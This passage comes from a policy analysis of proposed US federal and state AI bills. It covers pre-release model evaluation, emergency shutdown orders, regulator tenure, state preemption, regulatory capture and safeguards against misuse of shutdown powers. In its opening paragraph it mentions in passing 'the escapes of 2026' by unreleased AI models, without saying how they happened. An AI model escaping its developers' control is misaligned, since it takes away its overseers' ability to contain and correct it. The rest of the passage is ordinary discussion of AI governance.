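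The center's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. The escapes of 2026 involved models that had not yet been released. The center would need many more staff. Five evaluators at each of five companies would cost about $5 million a year at top British salaries, which is half the center's reported 2026 budget. The center would also still need people to write the standards.

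The biggest practical difference between the bills may be when they would take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the government would have six months from passage to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor. The government could take six months to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after the first license. The government might therefore have an emergency power under the SAFE AI Act for a year or more without the inspectors who would tell it when to use that power.

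Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues expect the Democrats to control the next Congress, which should help such bills pass, but President Trump can still veto them.

### Earlier drafts and the aviation model

Federal proposals changed quickly over six months, especially on state law. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft, apparently the one known as the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Rep. Ted Lieu proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’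 under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this draft would still have overridden state AI laws. Bills that clear committee can also still be far from passage. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer without reaching a vote of the full House.

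Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June for an AI regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Of the three December bills, the MONITOR Act comes closest because it would require developers to get approval before putting a model into service. Unlike the FAA, an AI regulator would have to write its detailed requirements first.

Anthropic's lobbying drew criticism in October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to block than they already were. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that leaves it more freedom, so legislators shouldn't rely on any developer's draft.

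### Protection from dismissal

An official who can shut down a large company's product will make powerful enemies. The usual protection is a fixed term during which the president or governor can dismiss the official only for a stated reason, such as neglect of duty. This protection has become unreliable for federal bodies.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing any of the reasons the law allows. A court ordered her reinstatement. That September, the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about whether Congress can restrict the president's power to dismiss such officials. The case matters for an AI regulator however the Court ruled, because Slaughter was out of office for most of the time it was in the courts, and a frontier model can be developed, released and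 replaced in less time than that.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't rely on this kind of protection for the regulator's head, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. Duties written into law would protect a federal board more safely, as they did the reactor committee in 2025.

States have more freedom to protect board members from removal, because *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal constitution, while a governor's powers depend on the state's own constitution. California's constitution, for instance, gives members of the Public Utilities Commission six-year terms and allows only the Legislature to remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. An ordinary law could also give members of an AI board fixed terms and limit the reasons for removing them, but a later Legislature could repeal it.

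In 2002 a California appeals court objected to the state's Coastal Commission because legislative leaders appointed most of its voting members and could remove them at will. The Legislature then gave those members fixed terms, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the revised arrangement in *Marine Forests Society v. California Coastal Commission* (2005). An AI board with some members chosen by legislators should therefore have fixed terms from the start.

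A shutdown order places a large burden on the public, so an elected governor should be able to replace a director who makes that decision badly. The board members who later judge whether the order was justified need more protection from removal, because their value depends on being able to disagree with the governor.

### State laws, delay and misuse

The White House objects that conflicting state laws will hold back American AI companies. This argument is stronger for shutdown orders than for incident reports. A company can send slightly different forms to California and New York without much trouble. But a frontier model usually runs as one national service, so if a California official shut it down, a hospital in Texas could lose it too, even though Texans have no vote on who that official is.

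Congress could settle the matter through preemption, under which a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. The president can't preempt state laws alone, so Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge them in court. Congress can set a ceiling, which prevents states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which allows them to. In a letter to the Senate in September, ARI (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other groups asked for a floor, with binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

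A single national regulator would be the better choice for emergencies if it had enough staff and used its powers fairly. Until one exists, a blanket ban on state laws would remove the only statutory supervision of developers in the United States. A reasonable compromise would let a state order a short halt that lapses when a federal official takes over the case. States could keep their stricter rules on reporting and audits.

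The administration already has considerable informal influence over developers. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a White House process with the companies, many details of which are confidential. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current practice of approving models before release. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. So the White House and its critics disagree more about who should check models and whether the rules should be public than about whether government should check models at all.

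Secrecy makes regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, more likely. If a few large developers help write confidential rules, outsiders can't tell whether the rules are weak or shut out smaller competitors. The FRONTIER Act's July text reduces the risk of shutting out smaller competitors by applying its heaviest duties only to very large companies. California's proposed minimum standards would cover all AI developers and could be much harder on small ones unless the state writes lighter rules for them.

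Approval before release would also cause delay. A six-month review of GPT-5.6 Sol starting in July 2026 would still have been under way when OpenAI's two much stronger successors arrived. Delay can harm safety too, because security teams use new models to find and fix flaws. A regulator could shorten the wait by having evaluators follow a model during training, as the SAFE AI Act would allow, but that would require more staff.

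State rules could also lead companies to move work elsewhere. The Legislative Analyst's Office warned that California companies might change their research and investment decisions in response to the proposed commission, which could affect tax revenue. A company that moved its automated research to another state might avoid a California cap without making the research any safer.

The most serious objection to emergency shutdown powers is that officials could misuse them. A president or governor could claim that a model posed a serious and immediate danger when the real reason for shutting it down was that it had embarrassed the government before an election. The evidence would probably be secret, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether the emergency was real. Even a brief shutdown could do the company lasting damage.

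The law could make this harder by requiring the official to give the developer written reasons within a day, ending every order after a few days unless a board extended it, and letting the company go to court immediately. Judges would face much the same technical questions as the official, with little more time, so the court would need its own expert adviser and a complete copy of the logs.
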